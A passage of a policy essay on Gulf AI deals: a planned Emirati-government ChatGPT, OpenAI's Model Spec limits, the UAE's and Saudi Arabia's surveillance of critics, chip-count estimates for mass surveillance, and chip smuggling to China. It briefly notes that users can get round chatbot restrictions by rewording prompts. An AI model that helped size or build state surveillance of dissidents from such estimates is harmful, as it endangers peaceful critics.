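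Some of the changes that followed were socially liberal. Saudi Arabia let women drive from June 2018, reopened cinemas and relaxed the separation of men and women in public. Around the same time, the authorities arrested several of the women who had campaigned for the right to drive. The crown prince was willing to grant a freedom but not to let citizens take credit for demanding it. A defender of engagement can count the social changes as progress if the claim is only that people's lives become freer, not that they gain power over their rulers.

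Kwon's argument gives no date or measure by which it could be shown to be wrong. OpenAI could name the changes it expects, such as the release of prisoners held for peaceful speech or an end to prosecutions for criticising officials, and say when it would reconsider the partnership if they didn't happen. Otherwise, another ten years at 18 points would be compatible with the argument.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

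Given the research on information, the product itself matters because a censored chatbot would remove the most plausible route by which ChatGPT could make the UAE freer. Kwon touched on this at an economic forum in Malaysia in May 2025, using the UAE as his example. He described OpenAI as the engine and the partner countries as doing the steering (Fortune, 2025). That offer is attractive to a government worried about dependence, but it also means the partner can influence the product.

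Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Semafor, 6 February 2026) that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, which OpenAI officials told him was for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

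That last claim comes from one anonymous participant and describes what the customer wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to. The details were still under negotiation. "For use by the government" also leaves open whether civil servants would use the chatbot themselves or ministries would offer it to the public. Offering it to the public would matter far more for political freedom.

OpenAI makes such a version by giving a finished model further training, known as post-training, to adjust how it responds, because building a new model would cost too much. This training can improve how well the model handles a dialect. Developers can also use it to make the model avoid a subject or favour a point of view.

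Albergotti expects governments to find AI much harder to control than social media. A model may answer the same question differently on different days, and users can often get around its restrictions by rewording their prompts. People can also run open models on their own machines, and small ones already fit on a phone. If he is right, a restricted ChatGPT would sometimes give answers it was meant to withhold, and residents who cared enough would find other sources, though the Beijing experiment suggests that most people would not look for them.

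### What OpenAI has promised, and for which products

OpenAI published its policy on adapting ChatGPT to particular countries on the day Semafor's story appeared. The policy contains two sets of promises, and the first covers every use of OpenAI's models, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes", and it promises to protect users' privacy.

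The other set covers only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT app. It includes the promises to keep the balance of facts and to disclose omissions required by law.

The distinction comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) encourages developers who build products on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises, but does not require them to. OpenAI's reason is that the promises "may not make sense in all cases". That is reasonable for a company that wants its customer-service bot to discuss only refunds, but the exemption also covers a government ministry.

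The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which the model can drop when the context suggests it should. OpenAI places the rule about taking an objective point of view at the user level, so a developer can switch it off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model argues against the policy when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI treats this as correct behaviour, though it acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction.

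OpenAI justifies giving developers this freedom partly by expecting that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" will lose users in an open market. That is a reasonable expectation for shopping apps, but a government department has no competitor for residence permits, so applicants can't switch if its rules are too restrictive.

### One question in two versions

The authorities arrested Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights activist, in 2017. The following year, a court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his social media posts. Suppose a resident of Abu Dhabi asks why Mansoor went to prison.

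**In the global ChatGPT**, the consumer promises apply. A good answer would give the charges, the government's claim that he spread false information and stirred up hatred, and the view of United Nations experts and human-rights groups that the state had punished peaceful speech. The Model Spec includes an example of a sensitive historical question, about the Tiananmen Square massacre. OpenAI counts both a refusal and an evasive answer about the square's architecture and history as violations.

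If Emirati law prohibited the criticism, OpenAI could remove it from this answer, so long as it added the notice. The Model Spec exempts legal compliance from the rule that local adaptation must not override its binding principles. The resident might therefore read only the government's account of the case, followed by a notice that the law prevented ChatGPT from including other material. The notice would still be useful, because she would learn from it that there was another side and that the state did not want her to read it.

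Google tried the same approach in China. It opened a censored search engine there in 2006, arguing that limited information was better for Chinese users than none. It told users when it had removed results. In 2010, after hackers targeted the email accounts of Chinese human-rights activists, Google stopped censoring and redirected its users to Hong Kong. The notices were more honest than silent censorship, but they did not persuade Beijing to censor less in those four years. OpenAI's policy also does not cover what the company would do if a government banned the notices.

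In the government version, the answer depends on who provides the product. If OpenAI offered it to the public as a consumer service, all the consumer promises would apply, and a pro-monarchy line would break them. If a ministry or G42 ran it, the operator could tell the model to give the official account of Mansoor's case. OpenAI would encourage balance and a notice but require neither, though its usage policies prohibit some forms of deliberate deception.

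| Promise | OpenAI's own ChatGPT | Version run by a ministry or G42 |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution or mass surveillance | Applies | Applies |
| No large-scale manipulation or erosion of civic participation | Applies | Applies |
| Local adaptation leaves the balance of facts alone | Applies, except where the law requires removal | Encouraged |
| Users see what type of content is missing, and why | Applies | Encouraged |

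The universal limits would still rule out some requests. An official could not use the model to list people who had written in support of Mansoor, since that would serve persecution. A public chatbot that told hundreds of thousands of residents that Mansoor was a dangerous extremist might count as large-scale manipulation. But OpenAI would decide whether it did, and the company has not published a test for distinguishing manipulation from an official point of view.

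The resident could also ask the global version. Albergotti reported that OpenAI would keep offering it in the UAE, and the Model Spec treats the consumer products as the place where users can always find a transparent answer. This is a substantial protection while it lasts. Researchers could check it by asking ChatGPT the same questions in Abu Dhabi and London, in Arabic and English, several times each because the answers vary. Nobody outside the Emirati government could run this test on a chatbot available only to its staff.

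### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and the promises appear to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the "red-line principles", the section that contains both sets of promises, unchanged. The order of authority was also fundamentally the same, so a ministry acting as a developer can still set a point of view. Seven months earlier, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI had also promised never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its consumer ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover a version run by someone else.

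Two smaller changes could affect the Mansoor question. OpenAI added a default that its models should follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In a country where people avoid criticising the ruling family in public, a model might treat this default as a reason to be polite or to say nothing. Mowshowitz also noticed that the new text puts more emphasis on obeying applicable laws when explaining the purpose of the root rules. The earlier edition mentioned laws too, so this may make little difference in practice.

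OpenAI's models also do not always behave as the document prescribes. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits they "do not yet fully reflect" it. Only tests of the deployed product can show whether users in the UAE get what OpenAI has promised.

### What has launched in Abu Dhabi

As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the specialised ChatGPT had launched, but the Abu Dhabi government already uses OpenAI's models in another form. On 2 November, Sam Altman was in the emirate for the signing of four agreements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Under one, the government is turning its regulations into a form AI systems can read, so the models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The first pilot covers food imports and runs on chips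 inside the UAE. A senior official said the partnership began in early 2026, according to Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, and the government hopes to cut waits from days to minutes.

This is far from the censorship that critics fear. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. An importer who can see which rule blocked a shipment is better protected against an arbitrary official. That is a modest liberal improvement, but it gives the public no more say in the rules.

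Another agreement could matter more for political information. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, signed a five-year deal to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. OpenAI has already adapted ChatGPT to the local curriculum for a pilot in schools in Estonia, a democracy. If Emirati schools use an organisational subscription or a product built by Inception42, OpenAI's promises on balance and notices will be optional there. A pupil who asked about Mansoor in class might then get the official account with no notice, but a fuller answer from the ordinary app at home.

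## Could the computing power be used for repression, and what prevents it?

A chatbot that gives only the official account limits what people can learn. A government that used the same chips to read people's messages could find out who rejected that account and arrest them. Human-rights critics of the Gulf deals fear this kind of surveillance. They argue that the Emirati and Saudi governments want to find and punish peaceful critics, that American computing power will make them better at it, and that no law or company will stop them. Jan Völkel, the Ottawa professor who doubted OpenAI's promises, told Computer Weekly that he expected "more efficient online surveillance of journalists, critics".

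The exports are responsible for repression only if all three claims are true. For example, if a government could do the same spying with hardware it already owns, refusing to sell it chips would protect nobody.

### The Emirati record

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, the imprisoned activist, received text messages with links that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying. Its researchers Bill Marczak and John Scott-Railton found in *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) that the links would have installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and let its operator listen through his iPhone. They thought the operator was probably the Emirati government. Security forces arrested Mansoor seven months later.

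Ahmed Mansoor's 2018 conviction rested partly on his use of email and WhatsApp to contact human-rights organisations, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The trial was closed, so outsiders cannot tell how prosecutors obtained the messages. In July 2024 a court gave him another 15 years, and judges rejected his appeal in March 2025. PEN International's *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor* (November 2026) lists him as still in prison, with terms totalling 25 years. The authorities deny mistreating him but have not let independent observers visit.

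The second sentence came from a mass trial of at least 84 people over an advocacy group they had formed in 2010, which prosecutors called a terrorist organisation. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025* lists a 2011 petition for political reform among the acts behind the convictions. The court convicted 53 defendants and dismissed the cases against 24 others. In June 2025 the Federal Supreme Court reversed the dismissals and gave all 24 life sentences, bringing the number of life sentences to 67, according to Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2025). At least 60 of the defendants had already been convicted over the same group in 2013.

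The government has also hired foreign experts. *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries* (Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman, Reuters, 2019) described Project Raven, in which more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives helped the UAE spy on militants, foreign governments and human-rights activists, including Mansoor. One of their tools could break into an iPhone using only its owner's phone number or email address. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges that included supplying their hacking skills without the licence required by US export law.

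ToTok, a free messaging app, gathered information from far more people. The UAE blocks most internet calling services but allowed this one. In December 2019 The New York Times, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, reported that Emirati intelligence was using ToTok to follow its users' conversations, movements and contacts (as recounted by DW). Fortune (2019) noted that the newspaper had linked the app's publisher to DarkMatter, the Abu Dhabi company that ran Project Raven. The developers denied spying. Apple and Google removed the app, and Google briefly reinstated it before removing it again in February 2020. Reporters also traced ToTok to G42, which can now import advanced AI chips without a licence.

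More recent cases are mixed. Lebanon deported the poet Abdulrahman Yusuf al-Qaradawi to the UAE in January 2025 over a social media post criticising three Arab governments. The Emirati president pardoned him in September 2026 (Stockwood, 2026, *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon*). The same month, Human Rights Watch reported that the UAE was still holding Samuel Peter Oyay, a South Sudanese commentator, without charge a year after his arrest.

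The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* also lists credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people living abroad, and concludes that the Emirati government took no credible steps to punish the officials responsible.

### Saudi sentences for online speech

Saudi courts have imposed very long sentences for posts that few people read. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, received six years in 2022 for supporting women's-rights activists on Twitter. An appeal court raised her sentence to 34 years. Later rulings cut it to 27 years and then to four, and she left prison in February 2025. Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with a handful of followers, received a death sentence in 2023 for his posts and YouTube activity. An appeal court overturned it the next year, and a new ruling gave him 30 years.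 In June 2025 the state executed Turki al-Jasser, a journalist it had held since 2018, for treason and terrorism. Press-freedom groups believe it executed him for his writing, including an anonymous Twitter account.

Saudi agents unmasked anonymous users by the old method of recruiting insiders. American prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with looking up users' private details for Saudi officials in 2014 and 2015. One fled to Saudi Arabia, and a jury convicted the other in 2022. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* also recounts reports that Pegasus spyware infected the phones of people close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before Saudi agents killed him in 2018.

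The evidence is therefore strong that both governments intend to repress at least their known critics. But they have used spyware, informants, a free app and harsh courts, none of which requires a large data centre.

### How many chips surveillance needs

Searching for a face takes little hardware. A typical system turns each face into a list of about 512 numbers and looks for the closest match. A 2018 Chinese police contract called for a system covering at least 30 million people. At two bytes per number, 30 million faces take up about 31 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single AI chip from 2020. The UAE's roughly 11 million residents would take up just over a third of that space.

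Finding faces in live video takes more computing power, but small chips can handle it. Arab Center Washington DC reports that Riyadh has more than 1,600 AI-equipped cameras in its parks and squares. If one small data-centre chip can process 30 video streams, 54 chips would be enough for all of them. Dubai already runs a city-wide system, Oyoon, that analyses camera footage to detect and predict crime.

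Processing speech and text takes more computing power, and having a model reason about each person takes far more. The estimates below assume that an H100 can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, read 5,000 tokens a second or write 2,000 a second, and that a Blackwell chip does the work of 3.4 H100s. Each figure could be several times too high or too low.

| Task | Assumed workload | Blackwell chips needed |
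|---|---|---|
| Search the faces of all UAE residents | 512 numbers per face | 1 |
| Read every resident's messages | 5,000 tokens per person a day | about 40 |
| Transcribe every resident's phone calls | 10 minutes per person a day | about 225 |
| Describe what 300,000 cameras see | One image per camera a second, 1,000 tokens each | about 18,000 |
| Have an AI agent investigate every resident | 1 million written tokens per person a day | about 19,000 |

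The first three tasks together need fewer than 300 chips, less than 1 per cent of what G42 or Humain may buy under its November 2025 licence. On paper, about 3,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips could do the same work, and Huawei was offering thousands of them to Gulf customers in 2025. China could equip a national system for searching faces and reading messages, although it could not supply enough chips to fill the Abu Dhabi campus. Exporters can fairly say that an American refusal would probably have prevented little surveillance of this kind.

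That defence is weaker for the last two tasks. Each would use more than half of one 35,000-chip licence, or about 7 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. A government could instead screen everyone lightly and use an agent to investigate only the most suspicious 1 per cent, which would take about 190 chips. With large numbers of advanced chips, it could investigate everyone closely.

A lack of access to information can limit a state's surveillance more than a lack of computing power. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them, and more chips do not help a state break that encryption. To get messages it can analyze, the state first needs spyware, a seized phone or an app such as ToTok.

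### What language models add

Older monitoring software searches for keywords, so it misses sarcasm, nicknames and dialect, and produces many false alarms that someone has to read. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and still could not follow everyone. A language model removes much of the need for human readers because it can flag a message in Gulf Arabic that mocks the ruling family, connect it to the writer's travel and friends, and draft a summary for an officer.

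Language models also invent facts and misread jokes, and the Emirati and Saudi trials described above give little reason to expect courts there to throw out the resulting accusations for lack of good evidence. Arab Center Washington DC notes that face recognition also makes mistakes, more often with darker-skinned women, and that migrants, who make up 88 per cent of the UAE's residents, are badly placed to challenge them.

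There is little public evidence that either Gulf government uses language models for repression. Abu Dhabi's known OpenAI projects concern permits and schools. Those who predict that repression will follow base this on the governments' past conduct and on what the technology can do.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition AI, including about 28,000 from police and other security agencies. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest led local security agencies to increase their AI purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

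Whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder to measure, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather conditions that make protests more likely for reasons unrelated to policing. They found that the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI bought together with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. Police forces that had bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

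Unlike the weather, the amount of AI each place had bought was not random, so places with more police AI might have differed in some other way that discouraged protest. Beraja and colleagues checked for this by looking at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found it had no significant effect on unrest. The main result is also less certain than its size suggests, because in the simplest version of the analysis it only just reaches the weaker of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

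For the Gulf, the comparison between police and hospitals may matter more than the main result. It suggests that the effect depends on who uses the AI, and that having a lot of it does not by itself make a country more repressive. A data centre that served only banks and clinics would be closer to the hospital contracts, but its general-purpose chips could be switched from analysing X-rays to analysing phone calls, which a hospital's software could not. The study also measured finished systems, including their software, in a country with frequent local protests. Public protest is rare in the UAE, so AI there would more likely be used to identify individuals who speak out.

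### Surveillance AI as an export

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias.

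Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest went with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal that year. American sales did not follow this pattern. Both findings support the exporters' view that China and the United States have behaved differently.

Another result supports the critics. Where autocracies and weak democracies bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, the quality of their elections and related institutions tended to decline. The decline was about as large where they bought American surveillance AI, although that estimate is less precise. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They think governments tightening control may buy surveillance tools and weaken elections as part of the same effort. If so, supplying American technology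 instead of Chinese gives the public little protection from a government that has already decided to tighten control.

The study covers products such as city-wide camera systems, which differ from chips and cloud services. A buyer of Nvidia chips still has to obtain software, data and staff. The finding about American sales is therefore a reason not to rely on the supplier's nationality, but it cannot show how a 1-gigawatt data centre would affect Emirati politics.

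### Human rights in export licensing

American export rules include a human-rights test. In October 2020 BIS, the export-control agency, said it would consider human rights when reviewing almost all applications to export items on its control list. The test is most explicit for "crime control" items, which include equipment for identifying voices and fingerprints. BIS can refuse a licence for these if the buyer might use them to violate human rights.

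BIS can also put a foreign organisation on the Entity List, and most American exports to it then require a licence. In 2019 it listed Hikvision, the camera maker, and several Chinese AI companies over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It listed NSO Group in 2021. In 2023 it confirmed in its rules that protecting human rights worldwide is a reason for listing.

The test is weak because it applies only when someone must apply for a licence. Officials may have considered human rights before approving the sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, but they published no findings. The July 2026 rule ended such reviews for chips bound for Emirati government agencies, and its text in the Federal Register never mentions human rights. The rule also lets those agencies receive eligible crime-control items without a licence, subject to the conditions of the STA exception,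 so BIS has loosened its control over some of the goods for which its human-rights test was clearest.

Saudi ministries and companies still need licences for advanced chips, which leaves officials a chance to ask how the buyer will use them.

In March 2023 the United States and more than twenty other governments also endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on export controls and human rights, which grew out of President Biden's Summit for Democracy. They agreed to consider human rights when reviewing exports that buyers could misuse for serious abuses, to share information about the risks, and to encourage companies to investigate their customers. Neither Gulf buyer was among the governments that first endorsed the code. An American official could cite it as a reason to restore the licence requirement for Emirati security agencies, but it does not oblige anyone to do so.

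### What companies are expected to do

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to avoid causing or contributing to abuses. Companies should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products through their customers, even if they did not contribute to them. A company should assess the risks before a sale, act on what it learns and keep checking afterwards. If a customer commits abuses, the company should use whatever influence it has. If it has too little and cannot gain more, it should consider ending the relationship.

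In Abu Dhabi, the principles would call for Nvidia to ask which agencies will use its chips and to refuse a sale if the answers were alarming. OpenAI and Oracle would have a continuing duty because they will provide services there for years. In 2020 the State Department published guidance on applying the principles to sales of products that foreign governments could use for surveillance. It suggests that sellers check the buyer's record, write human-rights protections into contracts and keep the ability to withdraw support. Neither document is binding, and a company that ignores them faces bad publicity and perhaps unhappy investors.

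Some companies have gone further than the law requires. Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 American suppliers in their trade study had announced bans on selling facial-recognition technology and similar products to some customers. IBM would not sell them to certain kinds of regime, Microsoft would not sell them to police departments, and Google would not sell them to any government. But Microsoft and Google also rent out general-purpose computing power, which customers can use to run their own surveillance software.

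Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show what a cloud provider can do when a customer uses its servers for surveillance. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, had stored huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had promised not to look at customers' data, so it investigated using its own business records. In September it cut off some of the services involved. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article.

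A provider that owns the servers can therefore enforce its rules, even against a military customer. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had spoken to people inside the unit. The Emirati and Saudi governments imprison critics for far less than that, so a similar leak is unlikely there, and a provider in the Gulf would need another way to learn of violations.

### A ministry with its own chips

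These safeguards are weakest if the government owns the hardware and runs a model that anyone can download. An example would be the UAE's interior ministry buying 300 Blackwell chips, enough for the first three tasks in the table, and running an open-weight model that reads Arabic well.

The American supplier needs no export licence, so BIS does no human-rights review. The supplier must still refuse the sale if it knows of a use that part 744 of the export rules forbids, but those prohibitions mainly concern weapons, military intelligence and listed organisations. Under the UN principles, the supplier should ask whether the system will be used for surveillance. If the ministry replies that it is for public safety, the supplier has no easy way to check and faces no penalty for accepting the answer.

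OpenAI's rules do not cover the ministry's model, and the open model's developer cannot enforce any terms of its own. A case OpenAI described in February 2025 suggests that users can easily move between the two kinds of model. OpenAI had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help coding a tool to monitor social media posts about protests. The tool itself appeared to run on an open model from Meta, so OpenAI could withdraw its help with the code but could not stop the tool.

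Emirati law adds little protection, because the UAE's 2021 data-protection law does not cover government data or personal data held by security agencies. Gulf governments have also published ethical rules for AI, but Arab Center Washington DC points out that these rules exempt security uses. Saudi Arabia's principles discourage mass surveillance and social scoring, but the authority that issued them cannot enforce them.

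Washington could later take Emirati agencies off the approved list or put the ministry on the Entity List. Either step would make new chips and spare parts harder to get, but the 300 chips already in the building would keep working.

A ministry would also find it harder to hire a contractor because, according to the Federal Register, the agencies' approval does not extend to their contractors. Most firms would need their own licence to import the chips, although G42 would not need one, at least until April 2027.

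### How much capacity will serve foreign customers

Defenders of the deals can reply that Gulf governments will use only a small part of the new data centres. Humain announced 84 megawatts in October 2026, of which 50 are for an American customer. Reuters reported terms in May 2025 under which American companies would have received four-fifths of the UAE's chips. Computer Weekly reported that Stargate UAE would serve users up to 2,000 miles away, from Central Asia to southern Europe, although its intended customers also included the Emirati government and public sector.

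The reply works well against the claim that a 5-gigawatt campus amounts to 5 gigawatts of surveillance. Chips processing queries for a bank in Greece cannot be used to read messages in Abu Dhabi at the same time. Foreign customers would also lose confidence in a host that kept taking back the machines they had rented.

But surveillance needs so few chips that a small share could be enough. If foreign companies used 99 per cent of the Abu Dhabi campus, the remaining 1 per cent would be 16,000 to 17,500 Blackwell chips. That is nearly enough to have an AI agent investigate every resident every day, and about 60 times the number needed for the three simpler tasks.

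To verify the reply, an outside auditor would need to see how many chip-hours each customer used, who ultimately owned each customer, and what happened to unrented capacity. The auditor could compare these records with each building's electricity use and network traffic, which would make a large customer difficult to hide. A customer using a few hundred chips could easily go unnoticed within the normal variation in both, so the auditor would also need a list of every government body with an account and a way to learn what the police and intelligence agencies among them were running. G42 and Humain have published no such breakdown, and an audit of their data centres would not cover chips a ministry had bought for itself.

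## Can chips and models in Gulf data centres be kept from China and from thieves?

The export argument also assumes that exporters can keep the technology out of the wrong hands, which for most officials in Washington means China's. A Chinese laboratory could have advanced chips shipped from Abu Dhabi, or rent them over a network while they stayed there. A thief could also copy the model running on the chips without taking the hardware. Each danger needs its own safeguards, because guarding the building wouldn't stop a Chinese customer with a valid account from renting chips, and checking customers wouldn't prevent the theft of a model.

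### G42's ties to China

Much of the suspicion falls on G42, which did a lot of business in China before it turned to American partners. It once held a stake in ByteDance, worked closely with Chinese technology and biotechnology companies, and used Huawei equipment. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned about these ties in classified reports.

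The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. American intelligence agencies learned of the alleged transfer in 2022, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The intelligence is still secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is, or whether G42 knew what Huawei would do with the technology.

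In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. The company denied having ties to China's government or military, but this was before the missile allegation became public. It has also changed its business in response to critics. Peng Xiao, its chief executive, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 could not work with both the United States and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Two months later he said it had sold all its Chinese investments. According to press reports, the fund that held many of them was taken over by Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investor linked to Sheikh Tahnoun. If so, G42 reduced its own exposure to China more than its owner's.

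Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The companies signed a binding assurance agreement they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. The New York Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Smith told Reuters that G42 would have to check who was using Microsoft's technology, and that Chinese firms could not use it to train models. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

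The agreement with G42 gives Microsoft a real means of enforcement, but the companies have not published the text, and no public inspection report confirms that the Huawei equipment is gone. The agreement also protects Microsoft's technology specifically, so it may not cover chips that G42 buys directly from Nvidia and rents to other customers.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling Nvidia's H100 chip, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* concluded that the evidence pointed to AI chips being diverted. It disputed a 2025 statement by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

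*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, about 13 times the number G42 may buy under its November 2025 licence. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that indictments and journalists had exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Those cases give only a minimum, so researchers use models to estimate the undetected smuggling. Their totals depend heavily on whether they assume investigators have detected half of all smuggling or a tenth.

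Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China through Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap in servers is hard to dismiss. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records to trace other restricted Nvidia chips to purchases by universities.

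Court cases show how smugglers work. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had relabelled some of the chips with a fictitious brand name. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

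None of these cases involves G42 or Humain, and BIS left both Gulf countries off its November list of places with a high risk of diversion. But in January 2025 a Reuters source named the UAE, along with Malaysia and Singapore, as a route for organised smuggling. Feldgoise explained that chips often pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor and then a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. A large sale to one named company in Abu Dhabi should involve fewer intermediaries than the trade through Dubai's many small resellers.

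### Moving a rack and inspecting a hall

The newest hardware is also harder to hide. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts. A few people can load one into a van, and an ordinary air-cooled server room can run it. The GB300 systems planned for Stargate UAE come as racks of 72 chips. Each rack weighs well over a tonne, draws about 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. G42's 35,000 chips would fill 486 racks. To steal 1 per cent of them, a smuggler would have to remove five racks, whereas the same number of chips in the older hardware would take up 44 servers.

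A smuggler could still take a rack apart, because the chips sit in 18 removable trays of four. The buyer would then need matching switches and cooling to reassemble the system, or would have to accept worse performance. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in December 2025 that smugglers had set up servers in a permitted country, let inspectors see them and then shipped them in pieces to China for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this and called it far-fetched. Two months later Reuters reported that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites the Reuters report in its case for tracking chips.

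An inspector in Abu Dhabi could count 486 racks in a morning, but detecting dummies would require turning racks on and testing them. If five of the racks were fake, testing 50 chosen at random would give a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, and testing 100 would give a 69 per cent chance. Repeated visits would improve the odds, provided the operator did not know the dates or the racks in advance, but even a perfect inspection would show only that the chips were there that day.

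American law-enforcement authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk chip shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can show that a shipment went somewhere other than its declared address, but it can't locate the servers once the buyer has unpacked them.

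### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove where it is. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres out and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The limits for a landmark in Abu Dhabi are as follows.

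| Time until the reply arrives | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Abu Dhabi or Dubai, but not mainland Iran |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Riyadh or southern Iran, but not China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | As far away as the western edge of China |
| 65 ms | 6,500 km | As far away as Shenzhen |

Cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign the number, so a chip in Abu Dhabi might take 5 milliseconds to reply and appear to be up to 500 kilometres away. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler in Shenzhen cannot get a reply to Abu Dhabi faster than the signal travels. Radio links carry signals faster than fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean the chip is up to 1,500 kilometres away. That still rules out China, whose nearest border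 is about 2,500 kilometres away.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, found in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that this method is less precise than GPS but much harder to fake. It also thought companies could add it cheaply, through software alone. Developers have since demonstrated it on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

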